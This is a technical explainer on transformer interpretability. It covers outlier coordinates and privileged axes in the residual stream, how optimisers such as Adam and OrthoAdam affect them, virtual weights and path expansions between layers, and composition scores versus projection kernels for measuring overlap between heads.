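The weights show a similar pattern. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each attention matrix connects to each coordinate of the stream, and flagged coordinates more than four standard deviations above the mean. In Llama-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate 2533 in the query matrices of all 32. A random rotation of the stream would spread these large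 weights across all its coordinates. They suggest that these coordinates are privileged communication channels, but large weights are weak evidence for that, because a head with large query weights on a coordinate still reads little from it if the normalisation before the head applies a tiny gain to that coordinate.

Qiu and colleagues found that in models with large outliers, the gains on the outlier dimensions are far below average, for example 0.006 against a mean of 1. Components that read the stream therefore receive almost nothing directly from these coordinates. But a very large coordinate makes the whole vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates more. On this account, an outlier dimension mainly controls the scale of the rest of the stream.

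To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models with various limits on the outliers. Training diverged when they capped stream values at 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Replacing normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest value from 6,000 to 73, but raised the loss by 0.259. The most informative comparison used models that already had gates on their attention outputs. Adding another small gate after each normalisation, which let the model rescale its input directly, cut the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. The models evidently benefit from rescaling but do not need outliers to do it.

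### What makes some axes special?

Elhage and colleagues wanted a measure of axis preference that did not depend on a cutoff for outliers. They chose *kurtosis*, which they computed over the coordinates of a single stream vector:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (x_k - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\text{average of } (x_k - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average coordinate. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with one nonzero coordinate out of 768 has a kurtosis of 766. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space follow a bell curve almost exactly, and so does a sum of many such directions, so a stream without special axes should score about 3. The trained model scored far above 3 in its own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The test works in one direction only, since a score of 3 is also possible in a privileged basis if the features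 themselves follow a bell curve.

They then tested two possible causes. The first was layer normalisation, a likely cause because it subtracts an average and has one gain per coordinate. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its coordinates were, if anything, more uneven.

The other possibility was numerical precision. Computers round off small numbers when adding them to large ones, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a fixed random rotation at every read from the stream and every write to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and another used a different one at each point. Both matched the ordinary model's loss, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. If rounding errors had made special axes useful,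 these models should have had higher loss.

In the model with a single shared rotation, the stream had no outliers, but they reappeared once the rotation had converted the stream into the coordinates that the layers' weights use. The model with a different rotation at each point had only slight traces of them, mainly in early layers. So the outliers appear in the coordinates of the weights, and they become large only when many layers share the same coordinates. This suggested that the Adam optimiser causes them, since it was the strongest remaining influence that depends on the coordinates of the weights. Elhage and colleagues called the conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model with a different optimiser.

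Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made that comparison with GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters. They also designed *OrthoAdam*, an optimiser that multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's scaling to the result, and rotates the resulting step back. OrthoAdam still scales each coordinate separately, but along axes unrelated to the stream's. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

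| Optimiser | Kurtosis of the stream | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also scales each weight separately) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained eight times longer than the others, so their perplexities are not directly comparable, but the difference in kurtosis is too large for the extra training to matter much. A 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories shows the same contrast. Its kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value under Adam and stayed close to that value under SGD with momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

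In their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues cut the kurtosis at the first token from 1,657 to 3.1, and at other tokens from 352 to 3.0, with almost no change in perplexity. OrthoAdam was only partly responsible. These runs also used a modified softmax that lets a head give almost no attention to any position, whereas the ordinary softmax forces the attention weights to add up to one. At 130 million parameters, they tested the two changes separately. OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis at later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but at the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. The modified softmax alone reduced it to 175.4 at the first token but did not reduce it at later tokens. It is not obvious why the softmax affects kurtosis, since it operates on positions and not on the stream's coordinates.

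Normalisation gains also matter. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and the modified softmax but gave RMSNorm one gain per coordinate again, the kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381. With ordinary layer normalisation, it rose to 188. These runs show that outliers can arise with separate gains and without Adam's usual scaling. Elhage and colleagues had found that they persist under Adam without separate gains, so either is enough to produce special axes. The work of Qiu and colleagues suggests why gains have this effect. A large component along any direction would rescale the stream, but a gain can suppress that component for all the readers at once only if it lies along a coordinate axis.

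Kaul and colleagues regard outliers as artefacts of the optimiser, while Qiu and colleagues say they serve a purpose. They disagree less than this suggests, since both groups trained models that performed as well or better with much smaller outliers, and neither thinks that outliers carry much information about the text.

It is less clear whether Adam's dependence on the axes helps training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse when Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that, when one layer type was rotated at a time, rotating the value matrices hurt a transformer most, whereas ResNet-50, an image classifier with a different design, lost almost nothing. These results are hard to reconcile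 with OrthoAdam's nearly unchanged perplexity. They are easier to reconcile with the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, because those models changed only the coordinates of the stream, while the GPT-2 experiment mixed weights from across the network. Adam may well benefit from some natural coordinates of the weights without needing any particular axes in the stream.

Newer optimisers could make special axes rarer. Muon, which rescales whole directions of a gradient matrix instead of single weights, does not depend on rotations, according to Singh. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a version of it trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. However, the embeddings write directly to the stream, and developers usually still train them with Adam. There is also little evidence so far on how Muon affects outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared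 models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks and found lower kurtosis with Muon on four, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and almost no difference on the other two. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it is a weak test of how special axes form.

### A slight preference across many coordinates

Only a few coordinates are outliers, and studying them reveals little about the hundreds of others. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested whether ordinary coordinates have meanings that recur across models. They used 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

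They gave two models the same 627 sentences and recorded each coordinate's average value for every sentence. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most correlated coordinate in the other model, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one of the models. A rotation preserves all distances between sentences, so any drop in correlation must come from the choice of axes. They also standardised the coordinates to keep a few very large ones from dominating the result.

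With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for randomly rotated ones. Both the correlation and the difference (0.021 before rounding) are small. At a correlation of 0.27, a coordinate's best match accounts for only about 7% of its variance. Rotated axes do nearly as well because the models share much of their geometry, and among several hundred axes one will usually overlap with any given target. But the difference was positive in all 12 pairs of models, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027, and in every pair the correlation fell as the rotation increased. A second Pythia-160M with a different random seed matched the reference better, at 0.30, but lost about as much from rotation as the other models did.

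The original axes also aligned better than rotated ones with linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054, and 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed it, depending on the property. De Varda and colleagues' simple linear predictors of these properties concentrated their weight on fewer coordinates in the original basis than in random rotations.

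For every comparison, they also searched for the rotation that gave the highest score, and it beat the original axes in all 12 models. In one experiment comparing a model with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, the score was 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the original axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The gap between the original axes and the best rotation was larger for other models and for linguistic properties. One rotation fitted to all the linguistic tasks together did about as well as rotations fitted to each property separately. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

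Most of this preference seems to come from training. Across five sizes of Pythia, the average advantage of the original axes rose from 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible here too. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it could come to represent what those neurons respond to, and different models often develop similar neurons. They have not tested this, and the studies of Adam measured the size of coordinates, not their meaning.

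*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. If those rotations were completely random, the original axes of two models would match no better than rotated ones. They do match better, but the gap is small enough that a large rotation between the models remains plausible.

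### Consequences for the study of subspaces

Measures that compare what one component writes with what another reads do not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the stream by $Q$ turns the reader $R$ into $R\,Q^{\top}$ and the writer $W$ into $Q\,W$, so their product is still $R\,Q^{\top}Q\,W = RW$. The same cancellation works for any invertible matrix, with its inverse in place of the transpose.

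Lengths and angles are less robust. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are almost parallel. In a model without normalisation, one could stretch the stream this way without changing any output, so the angle between two write directions would have no definite value. Normalisation rules out such stretches and allows only rotations, which preserve angles. Measures of overlap between subspaces are therefore well defined in real models, if the analyst first folds the gains into the readers. Gains as small as 0.006 can change a read subspace considerably.

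A measure that ignores rotations also ignores anything special about the original axes. If two heads both write heavily to an outlier dimension, their write subspaces will overlap, but we can't tell from the overlap alone whether they share a volume control or a direction that carries information about the text. To find out, we have to inspect the coordinates, or delete the outlier dimensions and measure again. Studying coordinates only one at a time would miss far more, because the best rotations de Varda and colleagues found beat the original axes by a wide margin.

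## How do virtual weights connect layers that are far apart?

In GPT-2 small, the virtual weight between a neuron in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 9 is the strength of the link between them. The model has no stored matrix for this link, but multiplying two matrices that it does store gives the weight.

### One matrix from two

Suppose a component adds the vector $Wz$ to the stream, where $W$ is its matrix of output weights and $z$ holds the numbers it computed from the text. A later component multiplies the stream by its input matrix $R$. Leaving normalisation aside for now, it receives

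$$R x = R\,(Wz + x_{\text{rest}}) = (RW)\,z + R\,x_{\text{rest}}$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else in the stream. The virtual weight is the matrix $RW$. It is the same for every text, while $z$ varies, and rotating the stream does not change it either.

The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. In a four-dimensional residual stream, let neuron A have output weights (1, 0, 2, −1) and let neuron C, several layers later, have input weights (1, 3, 1, 1). The virtual weight is 1 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 2. If A's activation is 3, A contributes 6 to C's input.

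Two components have a virtual weight between them whenever one reads the stream after the other has written to it. In GPT-2 small, this gives 9,504 pairs of heads and about 623 million pairs of neurons. Heads in the same layer have no virtual weights between them, because they all read the stream before any of them has written to it. Neurons can read what the heads in their own layer write in GPT-2, but not in the Pythia models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) notes that Pythia computes each layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel.

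Training cannot set all these weights independently. Two MLP layers of GPT-2 small have 9.4 million virtual weights between them, but these are computed from only 4.7 million stored numbers, and the matrix they form has rank at most 768. Changing A's output weights to weaken its link to C would also change its links to other readers. So, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, no edit to the original parameters is equivalent to deleting a single virtual weight. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights among its tokens, positions, learned features and logits.

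### Why distance drops out of the formula

The product $RW$ has no factor for the layers between the writer and the reader, because each of those layers only adds its output to the stream. A vector written in layer 2 is therefore still in the sum at layer 11, unscaled. In designs without a plain sum, such as the original 2017 transformer and models that mix several residual streams, each layer in between contributes its own factor.

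A layer in between can still change what a later layer receives by adding to the stream. For example, suppose neuron B sits between A and C and has input weights (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and output weights (0, −1, 0, −1). Its nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones to zero. When A writes (3, 0, 6, −3), B's input is 1.5, so B adds (0, −1.5, 0, −1.5). C now receives 6 from A and −6 from B, a total of zero.

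The virtual weight from A to C is still 2, and A's vector is still in the stream, where another component could read it. But A has no overall effect on C, because its direct effect and its effect through B cancel. If other components push B's input below zero, B adds nothing and C receives the full 6. A's total effect on C therefore depends on the text, unlike its direct effect, which is all the virtual weight describes.

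Later layers can also mask a write without cancelling it. They might add large, unrelated amounts along the direction that C reads, or increase the norm of the residual stream, which makes normalisation shrink A's contribution.

### Every route through a two-layer model

In a transformer without MLPs, chains of virtual weights account for the whole computation once the attention weights are known. Take a model with two attention layers and no normalisation. Let $e_j$ be the initial stream at position $j$, let $h$ range over the heads of the first layer and $g$ over those of the second, and let $\mathrm{OV}_h$ be the OV matrix of head $h$. After the first layer, the stream at position $k$ is

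$$x_k = e_k + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{kj}\, \mathrm{OV}_h\, e_j$$

The second layer adds $\sum_g \sum_k A^g_{ik}\, \mathrm{OV}_g\, x_k$ at position $i$. Substituting the first expression into the second and multiplying by the unembedding $U$ gives the logits as a sum of four kinds of term:

$$U e_i + \sum_{h,j} A^h_{ij}\, U\,\mathrm{OV}_h\, e_j + \sum_{g,j} A^g_{ij}\, U\,\mathrm{OV}_g\, e_j + \sum_{g,h,j} (A^g A^h)_{ij}\; U\,\mathrm{OV}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h\, e_j$$

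Elhage and colleagues call this a *path expansion*, because each term corresponds to one path from the input tokens to the logits. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares it to perturbation theory, a method from physics that starts from a simple solution and adds successive corrections. The table gives the number of paths for a model with 12 heads per layer.

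| Route | Matrix applied to the initial stream | Number of routes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the logits | $U$ | 1 |
| Through one first-layer head | $U\,\mathrm{OV}_h$ | 12 |
| Through one second-layer head | $U\,\mathrm{OV}_g$ | 12 |
| Through one head in each layer | $U\,\mathrm{OV}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h$ | 144 |

Two layers with 12 heads each give 13 × 13 = 169 routes, because at each layer a route either passes through one of the heads or skips the layer. Twelve such layers would give about 23 trillion routes, so researchers can examine only a selection in deep models.

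The direct route depends only on the current token and its position, so it can learn little more than which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". All other routes can bring in information from earlier tokens.

The expansion is exact, but its attention weights depend on the text in a complicated way. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs on the same text. The first records all the attention weights, and the second uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Fixing the attention weights lets researchers study what information the heads move separately from why they attend where they do.

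### How one head changes where another attends

An earlier head can change a later head's attention by writing to the position that supplies the query, to the position that supplies the key, or to both. Wang writes out the effect exactly. At position $i$, let $w_i$ be the earlier head's output and $y_i$ the rest of the stream, so that $x_i = y_i + w_i$. The later head's attention score, before the division by 8, is then

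$$x_i^{\top}\mathrm{QK}\,x_j = \underbrace{y_i^{\top}\mathrm{QK}\,y_j}_{\text{earlier head absent}} + \underbrace{y_i^{\top}\mathrm{QK}\,w_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{w_i^{\top}\mathrm{QK}\,y_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{w_i^{\top}\mathrm{QK}\,w_j}_{\text{both sides}}$$

In *K-composition*, the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, and the virtual weight is $\mathrm{QK}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h$. In *Q-composition*, it enters the queries, and the virtual weight is $\mathrm{QK}_g^{\top}\,\mathrm{OV}_h$. The two can occur together.

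For example, suppose the QK matrix multiplies the first coordinate at position $i$ by the second coordinate at position $j$. The first coordinate at $i$ is 2 before the earlier head adds 1, and the second coordinate at $j$ is 1 before the earlier head adds 3. The score is 3 × 4 = 12, which is the sum of 2 × 1 = 2 without the earlier head, 2 × 3 = 6 from K-composition, 1 × 1 = 1 from Q-composition, and 1 × 3 = 3 from both sides together.

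Removing the earlier head's output from the keys alone lowers the score by 9, and removing it from the queries alone lowers it by 4. Removing it from both lowers the score by only 10, not 13, because the term that depends on the output being in both the keys and the queries is counted in each separate removal. This double counting matters for experiments that ablate separate pathways between layers. For example, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) ablates such pathways to find out which ones a two-layer model needs.

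Wang does not count the both-sides term as a separate channel. The term's matrix, $\mathrm{OV}_h^{\top}\,\mathrm{QK}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h$, contains the virtual weights of both K- and Q-composition, so it is zero if either of them is. Adjusted for the sizes of the matrices, the term can't be stronger than either. Across all the head pairs in GPT-2 small, it was at most 0.35 times as strong as the weaker of the two. These comparisons consider only the weights, so the both-sides term could still dominate the score on a text where the earlier head writes very large vectors at both positions.

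The virtual weight for K-composition uses the whole QK matrix, although $W_K$ alone produces the key. Wang explains that a key direction affects attention only if some query direction matches it. The product $W_K\,\mathrm{OV}_h$ would count everything that reaches the key, including parts that no query matches.

Induction heads can use either kind of composition. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an induction head would predict "Smith" next. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes two ways for a two-layer model to do this. With K-composition, a first-layer head copies information about "Mary" into the position of "Smith". A second-layer head then forms its query from the second "Mary", matches it with the key at "Smith", and attends there.

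With Q-composition, a first-layer head at the second "Mary" attends to the first "Mary" and copies its position vector. A second-layer head uses that vector as its query to attend to the next position. This method needs position vectors in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but models with rotary embeddings do not. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads also act on the name-mover heads through Q-composition.

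### Virtual attention heads

In *V-composition*, the earlier head's output enters the later head's values, so the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved. V-composition produces the 144 two-head routes in the table. Each route has the form of an ordinary head, with attention pattern $A^g A^h$ and OV matrix $\mathrm{OV}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h$, so Elhage and colleagues call it a *virtual attention head*. If both heads always attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. If the later head at position 9 gives weight 0.9 to position 6, and the earlier head at position 6 gives weight 0.8 to position 2, the route through position 6 gives position 2 a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

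Two successive movements of information amount to one longer movement, which can be summarised as a single head. Q- and K-composition can't be summarised this way because they change attention scores, which then pass through softmax.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 virtual heads made of two real heads and 380,160 made of three. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models make considerable use of them, especially for small tasks that don't need a full head, such as tracking whether a text is in the past tense. They had often seen heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already provide that information. But a virtual head has no parameters of its own, so training can't adjust it without also changing what at least one of its real heads does alone.

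A virtual head also has no separate activation to delete. Elhage and colleagues solved this by running a model several times with its attention weights fixed at their original values. In one run, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, which left only the direct route. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream. Because the heads had computed these outputs from the initial stream alone, this run included every single-head route but no virtual heads.

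In the two-layer model, adding the virtual heads improved the loss only slightly. The test doesn't measure the effects of Q- and K-composition, because the fixed attention weights already include them. It also doesn't show how much larger models rely on virtual heads.

### From neurons to transcoder features

A path expansion stops at an MLP neuron because the neuron's function $g$ is not linear. One route ends at the neuron's input, and a new one starts at its output. A token with embedding $e_j$ can reach a neuron with input weights $r$ directly, with strength $r \cdot e_j$, or through a head $h$, with strength $r \cdot \mathrm{OV}_h\, e_j$ times the attention weight.

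Virtual weights between neurons are often hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP layers with *transcoders*. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. Its units are called *features*, and each is meant to have one meaning. The transcoders for GPT-2 small had 24,576 features per layer, in place of 3,072 neurons.

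A feature has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$, which serves as its input weights, and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$, which serves as its output weights. If an earlier feature has activation $z$, its direct contribution to a later feature at the same position is

$$z\,\left(f_{\text{dec}} \cdot f'_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

where the prime marks the later feature. The dot product is their virtual weight. The formula describes a contribution to the later feature's activation only while that feature is active, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same product in image models, where only a fixed number of the features with the largest inputs stay active. There the formula holds only for features that make this selection.

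The embedding also writes to the residual stream, so one can multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found the largest products for "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This suggests, without the use of any example texts, that the feature detects European surnames, mostly Polish ones. For a connection through an attention head, they insert the head's OV matrix between the encoder and decoder vectors and multiply the result, $f'_{\text{enc}} \cdot \mathrm{OV}_h\, f_{\text{dec}}$, by the attention weight.

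Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read the stream at one layer but can write to it at that layer and every later one. A feature then has a separate decoder vector for each of these layers, and its virtual weight on a later feature uses their sum:

$$V = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} f_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot f'_{\text{enc}}$$

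Here $\ell_s$ is the layer where the earlier feature reads, and $\ell_t$ is the layer where the later feature reads. Distance now affects the virtual weight, because a later feature that is farther away receives more of the earlier feature's writes.

These weights describe the transcoders exactly but the original model only approximately. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as constants. This restores the original output, but the replacement model could still respond differently from the original to a change in the residual stream.

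### What a virtual weight leaves out

A connection through a head has an effect only when the head attends to the right position. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights at their values on a given prompt, which makes the direct effects between features linear. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these effects are exact but leave out how features influence attention patterns.

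A token's influence on where heads attend can be important. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the token "National" seemed to contribute almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly changes where heads attend, which their method did not cover. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns too.

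Even when two components write directly to the same reader, the effect of one can depend on the other. Suppose a ReLU neuron responds only when its total input is above 5, and two writers contribute 3 and 4. Neither has any effect alone, but together they produce an activation of 2. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for smooth functions and small changes, two changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to a reader's input have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects by approximately $\Delta_1^{\top} H \Delta_2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured outcome with respect to that input. Scoring each connection separately misses this term.

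Experiments are needed mainly to test indirect effects, because these pass through nonlinear components. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention fixed, changing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect, so such experiments are informative about effects further along the chain. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the resulting changes in later features and the influence their graphs predicted over all paths.

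The remaining complication is normalisation. With layer normalisation, a reader receives

$$R\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\tilde{R}\,x + R\beta, \qquad \tilde{R} = R\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ contains the learned gains, $\beta$ contains the learned constants, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $d$ is the width of the stream. The virtual weight should therefore be $\tilde{R}W$ rather than $RW$.

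The factor $1/\sigma(x)$, which depends on the text, stays outside the matrix. A route through several components gains one such factor at each read, as Wang notes, and these factors multiply. If $\sigma(x)$ can double between texts at each of two reads, the route's strength can vary fourfold even with the same attention weights.

Dunefsky and colleagues replace the normalisation factor with a constant estimated from the lengths of real stream vectors before and after normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues use the factor's actual value on each prompt, so their result is exact but applies only to that prompt. Turner and colleagues trained their small model without normalisation, so each of its routes between nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices.

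## How is the overlap between a writer and a reader measured from the weights?

The virtual weight between two heads of GPT-2 small is a matrix of 768 × 768 numbers, and each of the model's 9,504 pairs of heads has three of them. To compare so many matrices, researchers reduce each one to a single number. The *composition score* is the norm of the matrix divided by the norms of the two heads' own matrices. The division is needed because the norm alone grows with the heads' weights, even if the later head reads little of what the earlier one writes. The *projection kernel* ignores gains and compares only the subspaces. The two measures often give different results for which heads are most closely connected.

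### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021. For an earlier head $h$ and a later head $g$, the scores for Q-, K- and V-composition are

$$C_Q = \frac{\|\mathrm{QK}_g^{\top}\,\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F}{\|\mathrm{QK}_g\|_F\,\|\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F} \qquad C_K = \frac{\|\mathrm{QK}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F}{\|\mathrm{QK}_g\|_F\,\|\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F} \qquad C_V = \frac{\|\mathrm{OV}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F}{\|\mathrm{OV}_g\|_F\,\|\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F}$$

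Each numerator is the Frobenius norm of a virtual weight. Because of the denominators, doubling all of a head's weights doesn't change its scores. Rotating the stream or changing the coordinates of the 64 numbers inside a head has no effect either. The score lies between 0 and 1 and has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a writer excites or inhibits a reader.

Wang applies the same formula to any reader $R$ and writer $W$, including neurons and the embedding, and calls it the *coupling coefficient*:

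$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

For two neurons, the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the writer's output weights and the reader's input weights. For example, output weights (1, 0, 2, −1) and input weights (1, 3, 1, 1) have a dot product of 2 and lengths of √6 and √12, so their overlap is 2/(√6 × √12) ≈ 0.24.

The order of the matrices affects the Frobenius norm of their product, as Elhage and colleagues discovered after publishing their first diagram of composition scores. Moving the last matrix of a product to the front preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm, and their software used this shortcut for the norm as well. For example, let $A$ send (x, y) to (y, 0) and $B$ send (x, y) to (x, 0). Applying $B$ and then $A$ always gives zero, so $AB$ has norm 0, but applying $A$ and then $B$ gives (y, 0), so $BA$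 has norm 1.

The faulty formula happened to respond strongly to the connection that induction heads need and filtered out most others. In the original diagram of a two-layer model, only one first-layer head was connected to the induction heads. The corrected diagram still shows that connection, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

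### An average of squared cosines

The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. Let the reader have read directions $v_k$ with gains $\sigma_k$, and the writer have write directions $u_\ell$ with gains $s_\ell$. The reader's *gain share* for a direction is $p_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_{k'} \sigma_{k'}^2$, and the writer's shares $q_\ell$ have the same form. Wang proves that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

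where $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between $v_k$ and $u_\ell$. The writer sends a signal along $u_\ell$ with gain $s_\ell$. A fraction $\cos\theta_{k\ell}$ of it lies along $v_k$, and the reader multiplies that by $\sigma_k$. The squared norm of the virtual weight is therefore the sum of all the terms $\sigma_k^2 s_\ell^2 \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$. Dividing by the squared norms of the two matrices, which are the sums of their squared gains, turns the gains into shares.

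The shares on each side add up to one, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. It reaches 1 only if the reader and the writer each have a single direction and the two directions coincide. Ordinary heads have many directions, so their scores can't come close to 1, even if their subspaces are identical.

The identity also gives the score's chance value. The squared cosines between any vector and a full set of $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$. If we rotate a writer at random, every squared cosine in the formula has this average, so $C^2$ also averages $1/d$, whatever the gains. For GPT-2 small, this is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

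Weighting by gains assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions. As Yamagiwa and colleagues explain, the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the typical length of its output under that condition. Real stream vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Sanyal and colleagues found that heads have many high-gain directions along which their inputs rarely vary. Such a direction can raise a composition score without carrying any signal.

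### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the gains and computing the *principal angles* between a head's write subspace and a later head's read subspace. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until no directions are left. For example, a floor and a ramp that rises at 30 degrees share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees.

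To compute the angles, one chooses a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and puts them in the columns of two matrices, $U$ and $U'$. The singular values of $U^{\top}U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The projection kernel of two $m$-dimensional subspaces is the sum of the squares of these cosines:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2$$

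For the floor and the ramp, PK is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical $m$-dimensional ones. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, PK is the number of axes they share. More generally, if a head's output were spread evenly over its 64 write directions, PK/64 would be the share of the output's squared length that falls in the reader's subspace.

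The kernel equals the sum of all the squared cosines $\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$ in Wang's identity for the composition score, without weighting them by the gain shares. If all $m$ gains on each side are equal, every share is $1/m$ and $C^2 = \mathrm{PK}/m^2$. The two measures then rank pairs of heads identically, so any difference between their rankings comes from unequal gains.

### A worked example

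Suppose a stream has three dimensions. The writer adds vectors in the plane of the first two axes, and the reader reads from the plane of the first and third. The planes share the first axis and are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the projection kernel is 1. Only one of the four squared cosines in Wang's identity is nonzero, so $C^2$ equals the writer's gain share on that axis times the reader's.

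| Writer's share on the shared direction | Reader's share | $C^2$ | $C$ | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

A modest difference in gains can produce this range. The shares use squared gains, so gains of 3 and 1 give a split of 90% to 10%. The subspaces are the same in all four rows, but the squared score varies 81-fold.

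Which measure is more informative depends on the writer's inputs. If they vary equally in all directions, the pair in the last row exchanges very little, so the projection kernel overstates the connection. If they lie mostly along the direction with the small gain, the composition score understates the connection.

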